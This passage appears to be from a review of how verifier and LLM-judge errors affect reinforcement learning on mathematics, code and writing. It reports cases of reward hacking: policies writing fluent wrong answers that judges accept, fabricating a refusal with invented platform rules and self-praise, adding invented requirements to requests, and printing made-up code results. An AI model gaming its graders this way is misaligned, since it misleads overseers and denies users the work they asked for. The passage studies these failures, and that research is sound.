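| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |

The larger judges did less damage, but none of them made the policy better at arithmetic. Across all 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. The judges are only partly responsible, because the 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable progress even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when trained that way, so the judges do explain its lack of progress.

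Judges of similar size can differ widely in how easily a policy fools them. Three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

Most of the wrong answers were fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one problem, the task was to find how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

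Other experiments also found that training against a model judge can increase the share of wrong answers it accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained policies on GSM8K without letting them reason at length, using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an ordinary judge's verdicts got steadily less accurate during training, as the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

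*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges can also approve trivial text, even when they have the reference answer. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the flaw a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy already writes text that exploits it and how often the judge accepts that text.

### DeepSeekMath-V2, a judge that has to find faults

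The judge in Shao, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) grades natural-language proofs without a reference solution. To train it, mathematical experts graded a sample of proofs that a language model had written for competition problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.

The judge then learned by reinforcement learning. For each proof it wrote an analysis of any faults and gave a grade, and its reward was

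$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the judge's grade and $s$ is the expert's. A matching grade earns 1, a grade that is half a point off earns 0.5, and full marks for a worthless proof earn 0. The judge also had to follow a fixed format to earn anything.

This reward depends on the grade but not on the reasons for it. An expert would give 0 to the circular proof in the earlier example about $n^2 + n$. A judge that also gave it 0, but blamed an algebra mistake that wasn't there, would earn the full reward. Training could therefore produce a judge that grades correctly but invents faults to justify its grades.

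Shao and colleagues responded by asking the experts to score the judge's analyses as well, based on whether each fault was real and whether the faults justified the grade. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these quality scores, and the researchers multiplied the judge's reward by its prediction. An analysis with the right grade but invented faults now received little or no reward. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, some of the increase may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

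#### Rewarding the policy for admitting mistakes

With this judge in place, the policy could train on the grades its proofs received. But when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the judge could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

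$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the judge's grade for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the policy's grade for its own proof is close to the judge's and the meta-verifier approves of the policy's analysis. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case.

| Judge's grade for the proof | Policy's grade for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
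| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The judge gives a higher reward to a policy that admits a flaw in its proof than to one that hides it, but a correct proof scores higher than either. The policy gets the most reward if it finds and fixes its mistakes before it finishes.

#### Replacing the experts

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the judge needed new graded proofs to keep up. At first, experts graded them with the help of the judge's analyses. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure took over completely:

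1. The judge analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times. The analysis counts only if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest grade that it received, that becomes its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

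In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The procedure works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, for both models and people.

#### Who graded the results

According to expert graders, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs for each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half.

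Shao and colleagues also compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, and it scored higher in every area of mathematics. This is weaker evidence, because their own verifier graded the proofs and DeepSeekMath-V2 was the only one of the three models trained to score well with it. Proofs for the 2024 Olympiad shortlist problems improved with repeated self-correction, but the same verifier graded those too.

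### A stronger judge that the policy also deceived

Liu and colleagues studied judges for general requests, such as writing tasks, which have no proof or final answer to check. They wanted to know whether training with a judge that reasons before grading produces a better model than training with one that doesn't. Like Gao and colleagues, they needed a stand-in for ground truth, and chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. This reference judge graded the answers in about 164,000 training examples.

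The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same grades as the reference judge. The non-reasoning judges learned only the grades. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then were trained further on how close their grades came to the reference judge's.

Each of these judges provided the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got top grades from their own judge, but their grades from the reference judge fell. This over-optimisation is also familiar from reward models, and larger judges only delayed it. The policies trained with the main reasoning judges got high grades from both their own judge and the reference judge.

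The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means identical grades and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's grades for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| The same, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
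| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning, after imitating it | 85.9 | High by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, after imitating it | 89.3 | High by the end |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't predict which judges worked in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest did not seem to.

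The high grades came from another kind of hacking. In one example, the task was to write at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge instead produced a refusal, citing supposed platform rules against writing text. It then generated an end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal as correct, and a made-up rule against exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Their grading prompt already contained defences against such tricks, but gpt-oss-120b still rewarded this one after they added rules against it.

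The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a harder set of general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

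The policy still hacked the stronger judge, but the reference judge no longer detected it, most likely because the stronger judge had learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. A non-reasoning judge makes many mistakes that the reference judge doesn't share. If a policy exploits one of these, the reference judge's grades fall and the hacking is easy to see. A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning has fewer mistakes of its own, so a policy that keeps searching is more likely to find a trick that works on both. The reference judge then gives the policy high grades that look like real progress.

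The third and fourth rows of the table fit this explanation. Both judges reasoned and agreed equally well with the reference judge, but only the one that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning produced policies that fooled the reference judge. Policies also hacked their training judges more severely when those judges reasoned less, writing about 43 tokens per grade rather than about 200.

### Why one judge was useful and the other deceivable

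A proof judge has to make claims that another model can check, such as that the third step of a proof divides by zero. A judge that grades an essay from 0 to 9 makes no such claim, and the policy was free to invent the rules that determine whether a refusal deserves a 9.

The judges also learned from different sources. Shao and colleagues started with experts' grades, so the judge's training could correct errors that language models share. Liu and colleagues treated the reference judge's opinion as correct by definition, including on fake refusals. They simplified the experiment this way deliberately, but a developer who trains a judge on a stronger model's grades makes much the same assumption.

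Shao and colleagues also kept retraining their judge on the policy's latest proofs, so a mistake that the judge missed in one round could become a training example for the next. Liu and colleagues kept each judge fixed for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge's grades for their policies rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then quickly, which suggests that the policies took a long time to find the trick. In both projects, people had to read the outputs to learn what had earned the high grades.

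The projects differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The expert grades for DeepSeekMath-V2 also don't prove that its judge never accepted bad proofs during training. They cover the best proofs from a long search, and a judge that made such mistakes could still pick those out.

### Training a proof judge without grading every proof

Expert grades are slow to collect, so researchers have looked for other sources of labels. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) used three language models to judge each proof five times in total, and kept the proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each group of proofs with the same problem source, proof-writing model and prompt. If people disagreed with the models too often, *ProofVerifier* discarded the whole group.

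Eighteen of the 30 groups passed, with an average agreement of 94.3% between models and people. People spent less than 100 hours on the audits, while checking all of the roughly 20,000 proofs by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more. The filter can't remove an error that the models share and the samples miss. It also favours proofs that are easy to judge, because it drops every proof on which the models disagree.

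The judge's reward in this project depended only on whether its final verdict was right. A judge that guesses is right about half the time, so training reinforced a lot of bad reasoning. The first signs were repeated phrases, loops and abrupt conclusions, and training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps after they appeared. Yang and colleagues added a second model that cancels the reward when it finds these signs. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it doesn't check the mathematics, so the judge could still earn a reward for a fluent but invented fault.

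They also found that the judge was biased towards accepting proofs. Early in training, its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections, because a rejection has to locate a flaw. Some versions of GRPO give each token in a short answer more weight, which amplified these hasty acceptances. Giving every token the same weight led to long, repetitive answers, so the researchers used a mixture of the two weightings. On their test set of 238 proofs, the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 72.5% to 82.4% accuracy. GPT-5-mini, one of the models that had supplied the labels, scored 74.6%.

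#### Labels from Lean

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use the proof assistant Lean to label the steps of English proofs. They ask a language model to prove a theorem in numbered steps, each with an English sentence and the matching step in Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The English steps before the first failure are labeled correct, and the rest are labeled incorrect.

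A Lean step can also fail when the mathematics is correct, for example because of a typing error. A second model therefore reads the error message and tries once to repair the syntax. The researchers keep a failed proof only if this model attributes the failure to the mathematics. The resulting dataset contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, all labelled without human graders.

They used these labels to train a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads only the English text. For a proof containing an error, most of the judge's reward was the share of correct steps that it marked correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it marked incorrect. This product is zero if the judge marks every step correct, and usually also if it marks every step incorrect, so the judge couldn't do well by always giving the same answer.

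After the Lean training, the share of 200 new proofs in which the judge labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for solutions to mathematics problems, reached 60.3%. The new proofs came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours the Lean-trained judge, but it also scored higher on three of four outside benchmarks. The human-trained judge led by about eight points on the fourth, a set of short solutions similar to those in PRM800K.

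Lean's rejections are less reliable as labels than its acceptances. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. But in each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labelled incorrect to be sound. A judge trained on such labels may become too strict.

The LeanPRM paper suggests using its judge as a reward for a policy in future work, but nobody has yet reported doing so. The judge helps a little in choosing among finished proofs. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. In this method, a proof assistant checks only the judge's training data. During reinforcement learning, an ordinary language model would score the policy's output, and no proof assistant would catch the errors it missed.

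### Asking more than once

Another way to strengthen a judge, which takes fewer resources, is to run it several times and combine the verdicts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that a majority vote barely helps with proofs. They instead reject a proof if any check finds a fault.

Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw in a proof. If the checks are independent, at least one of eight will find the flaw 94% of the time, but a majority will find it only 6% of the time. Rejecting a proof whenever any check faults it also produces more false negatives. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, this rule rejects 15% of correct proofs.

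Huang, Tang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by checking the whole proof first, then its halves and then its quarters, and stopping as soon as they found a fault. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs, the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, but the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% to 81.6%. The researchers also read 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had accepted, and found that 9 contained a critical error the graders had missed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense.

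A strict rule therefore needs either a judge whose reported faults are usually real or a separate check on those faults. In DeepSeek's automatic labelling, a low grade counts only if the meta-verifier confirms the fault. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later system that trains the judge on a meta-verifier's scores and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks.

#### Panels of different models

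Asking different models should help more than asking one model repeatedly, if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged how the two sentences in a pair relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

The value of such a panel depends on how far its members' errors coincide. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, the panel carries as much information as

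$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. In Kohli's main test, $\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree.

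More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Their average accuracy was 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel that mixed frontier models with weaker open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was slightly less accurate, though, at 91.5% compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models, because the weaker models made more mistakes.

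These studies tested panels on fixed sets of answers, but a policy in training can learn to exploit errors that the judges share. Zhou gave the wrong answers from the GSM8K experiment to a strict panel of judges from three model families, and the panel accepted 55% of them. Training a policy directly against the panel's verdicts didn't solve the problem either.

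## Which verifier errors only slow learning, and which ones ruin it?

All the verifiers described so far make mistakes, but some mistakes do much more damage than others. Rule-based checkers that rejected about one in seven right answers still helped a policy improve at mathematics, while a verifier fine-tuned to be more accurate ended up rewarding the policy for answering "{". The damage depends on both the verifier's error rate and whether the policy can influence when the errors occur.

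The simplest case is a verifier whose errors are random. It rejects correct attempts with one fixed probability and accepts wrong ones with another, regardless of what else they contain. The policy can't learn to avoid or provoke such errors, so a short calculation gives their effect.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and $n$ the false-negative rate, the share of right attempts that it rejects. A wrong attempt then earns $f$ on average, and a right one earns $1-n$. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases in one formula, where $r$ is the true reward:

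$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verifier reward}] = f + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - f - n$$

$J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often has a $J$ of 0. The constant $f$ raises the expected reward of every attempt by the same amount, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The reward for a right attempt is then higher than the reward for a wrong one by $J$ on average, instead of by 1.

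GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the verifier accepts an attempt with probability $q = f + Jp$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The table applies this formula to three verifiers.

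| Verifier | J | Gap when the policy solves 50% | Gap when the policy solves 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rejects 30% of right attempts | 0.7 | 1.47 | 3.81 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong attempts | 0.7 | 1.47 | 1.48 |

The two faulty verifiers have the same $J$, but on the hard prompt the false positives remove two thirds of the gap, while the false negatives remove only a sixth. On a prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time, the false negatives remove two thirds and the false positives a sixth.

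$J$ is calculated from the share of right answers that a verifier rejects and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and it is easy to use shares of all answers by mistake. Cai and colleagues checked two verifiers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The rule-based verifier rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. As shares of all 500 answers, these errors are 10.4% for the rules, and 16.2% and 33.6% for the model. Subtracting these shares from 1 gives 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model, but neither figure is $J$.

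Cai and colleagues give the model's accuracy on this benchmark as 52%, which would mean about 260 right answers and 240 wrong ones. On those numbers, the rules reject 20% of the right answers, so their $J$ is about 0.8. The language model verifier accepts 69% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is about zero. With these error counts, its $J$ couldn't be above 0.04 whatever the model's accuracy.

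In the same paper, training on rewards from a language-model judge raised this policy's average score on six benchmarks from 25.2 to 29.6, while training on rule-based rewards raised it to 41.1. With Llama-3.2-3B as the policy, training on the judge's rewards lowered the average from 12.6 to 8.7.

#### Speed or destination

Rad and colleagues turn the formula into a prediction about whole training runs. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. In their idealised version of GRPO, $w$ changes at the rate

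$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average. If it is below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive, errors affect only how long training takes, provided that the policy sometimes gets the prompt right at the start.

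False negatives can still delay learning substantially. Without them, $w$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as much training. With them, it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the same reduction takes ten times as much. The rate drops because, when nearly every attempt is right, false negatives cause most of the variation in reward within a group, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer amplifies the rare real mistakes.

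Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below, which supports the claim that the sign of $J$ determines whether accuracy rises or falls. The runs went through the data only twice, so they don't directly test the claim that noisy runs end at the same accuracy as clean ones when training has no time limit.

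### How much random noise a run can take

According to Egashira and colleagues, Lv and colleagues reported in 2025 that training tolerates random flips of up to 40% of the verdicts with little loss. At that rate $J$ is 0.2. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training tolerated less noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. For each prompt, they inverted every test result for all 16 attempts with a chosen probability. The scores below are the best average test reward on 90 other problems, multiplied by 100.

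| Verdicts inverted | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 90.0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 59.9 |

Each row averages only four runs, so a loss of about two points at 20% noise can't be ruled out. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold. Even at 50% noise, where the test results carry no information on average, the model improved on its starting score of 48.7. The reward included a penalty for failing to put the program in a code block, and the noise didn't affect this penalty, so the model could still learn the format.

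Inverting every verdict in a group is a fairly mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, but because it happens to fewer than half of the groups, the updates still point in the correct direction on average. A group in which every attempt fails still gives no training signal, since after the inversion every attempt passes. Noise that inverts verdicts separately can give different rewards to attempts that deserve the same one. If all 16 attempts in a group fail and each verdict has a 10% chance of being inverted, at least one attempt passes by accident in 81% of such groups, and training reinforces it. These errors cancel out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

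The results fit this reasoning. Qwen3 8B's final score was 88.4 without noise. With 10% noise, it was 88.3 when inverting whole groups, 86.3 when inverting attempts separately, and 85.2 when inverting individual test results. The expected reward of an attempt is the same in all three noisy cases, and so is $J$. GLM4 9B, the other model in the comparison, also did best with whole-group inversions, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

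Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass. The decline with the smaller judge looks more like over-optimisation than noise, although the experiment doesn't show what the policy was exploiting.

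Noisy rewards can also damage abilities that the training task doesn't test. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, then tested it on general knowledge and common sense. Clean rewards left its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, almost unchanged at 61.1. Noisy rewards lowered that score from 60.7 to 50.0, and the score on a set of school science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

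### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows $f$ and $n$, it can undo their average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{J}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the verifier reward. With $f = 0.1$ and $n = 0.2$, a pass becomes +1.29 and a failure −0.14. A right attempt passes 80% of the time, so it earns 1 on average, and a wrong attempt earns 0.

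This correction would have no effect in standard GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values without standardising them within the group.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $n$. It multiplies the update for each accepted attempt by $n$ (+0.2 in the example) and for each rejected attempt by $n - 1$ (−0.8). These weights average to zero for right attempts and −0.7 for wrong ones. The method therefore learns by making wrong attempts less likely, and the probability they lose goes to the right ones.

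Cai and colleagues estimated $n$ during training by sending a tenth of the rejected attempts to TinyV, Xu and colleagues' small verifier. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Rules, with TinyV rechecking some rejections | 30.1 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
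| The same, plus the forward correction | 33.7 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking alone didn't help these three models, although it improved the score of a fourth by 0.4 points. Adding the correction helped all four. Some of the gain may come from a side effect: the corrected update no longer subtracts the group's average, so when every attempt in a group fails, the update makes all of them less likely instead of having no effect.

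Cai and colleagues also tried noise that depended on an answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats but 45% in others, so $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, whereas a theory of random errors predicts slower progress. With the corrections, the average reached 31.2 and 31.9. The verifier always gave the same verdict to the same answer to a problem, so its errors didn't average out over repeated attempts as random ones do.

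### Wrong answers in the answer key

A mistake in the answer key isn't random either. If the key is wrong for a problem, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts any attempt that gives the same wrong answer. $J$ is then negative for that problem, however accurate the rest of the key is.

*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key made up entirely of the model's own answers that had been marked wrong. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it reached with the correct key, which appeared to show that errors in the key hardly matter. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker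 had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, then checked the supposedly wrong answers against these lists. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong. Training on these gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on correct answers, which was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. When the answer key consisted of random numbers, the model ended up worse than before training.

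The model trained on its own mistakes still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, although $J$ was negative throughout. Since rewarding the format alone worked at least as well, most of the improvement probably came from the format. With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one. Training had made it more consistent without making it better at mathematics. It also earned more than twice as much reward on the wrong answer key as on the correct one, because the wrong key contained the answers it already tended to give.

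When half of the answer key was wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, including the forward correction. None clearly beat plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3% lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data did. This isn't surprising if $J$ is 1 on half the problems and negative on the other half, because an average error rate doesn't show which problems have a reward that favors wrong answers.

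Zhu and Kang repeated the comparison with human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Across five base models, training on the original examples led to 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key contains the same mistakes throughout training, but other errors become more frequent because the policy changes what it writes. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on the content of the prompt and the attempt, and they designed experiments to test the effects of such errors.

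The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers added one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Neither model had been tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model got right after training.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
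|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning: the true reward lagged behind the clean run but approached a similar level. With the 10% tolerance and the word "Certainly", the true reward rose but plateaued too soon, and the word "python" caused a collapse.

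In a plateau, the policy runs out of learning signal. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly every group gave no learning signal. The model kept the skills it had learned up to that point.

#### Why one word stalls training and another destroys it

Both words were irrelevant to arithmetic, and the verifier treated them identically. But the policy adopted the style of answer in which each word normally appears, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" worked through the sum, mostly correctly, while answers that mentioned Python contained code that was never run, followed by a made-up result.

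Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that attempt $y$ would get from a perfect verifier. In a group of eight attempts with two right answers, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.96, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

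They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's attempts. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Trigger phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
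| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding phrases that tend to appear with correct answers led to a plateau whether the phrases were common or rare, because learning the task also made them more frequent. Rewarding common phrases that tend to appear with wrong answers led to a collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt, which contains those words, and never gave an answer. Rare phrases of this kind did no harm, because correct answers earned rewards more often than the phrases did, and the phrases disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

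The overall error rate does not measure any of this. The OLMo run collapsed even though its verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A developer could estimate a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only by accurately grading a sample of attempts, and only for triggers that someone already suspects.

#### Fewer errors, worse result

A second comparison also shows that a lower error rate does not guarantee better training. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and changed it to accept them on only one side, either too high or too low. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer errors, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo.

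If a verifier accepts answers slightly above or below the correct one, the accepted range is still centred on the correct answer. If it accepts only answers that are exact or slightly high, a policy that aims for the correct answer loses its reward on half of its misses, while a policy that aims slightly high is still rewarded. This gives the policy an incentive to aim too high.

#### Extreme false negatives

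Egashira and colleagues also built a verifier that rejected every right answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly every answer, so its $J$ was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved almost as usual. OLMo instead got around the rule by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A false negative pushes the policy away from whatever triggers it, and if some right answers don't trigger it, the policy can learn to produce those.

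False negatives can do more than slow learning. If a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy learns nothing about those questions. The model can also learn to avoid false negatives in ways its developers don't want, such as by no longer answering in the user's language.

#### What makes an exploit likely

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier error only if some of its attempts trigger that error. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model already tuned to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, and its results matched the clean run. But the same model did worse than the untuned ones when the verifier tolerated slightly wrong answers. It could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding close answers did not help it improve, and its accuracy collapsed at most of the tolerances tested.

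Some triggers are hard for the policy to produce reliably, even if it produces them occasionally. Accepting any attempt whose length fell within a certain range usually only delayed training, because the policy had trouble controlling its length precisely. It did more than delay training when the range was wide or close to the length the policy would have settled on anyway.

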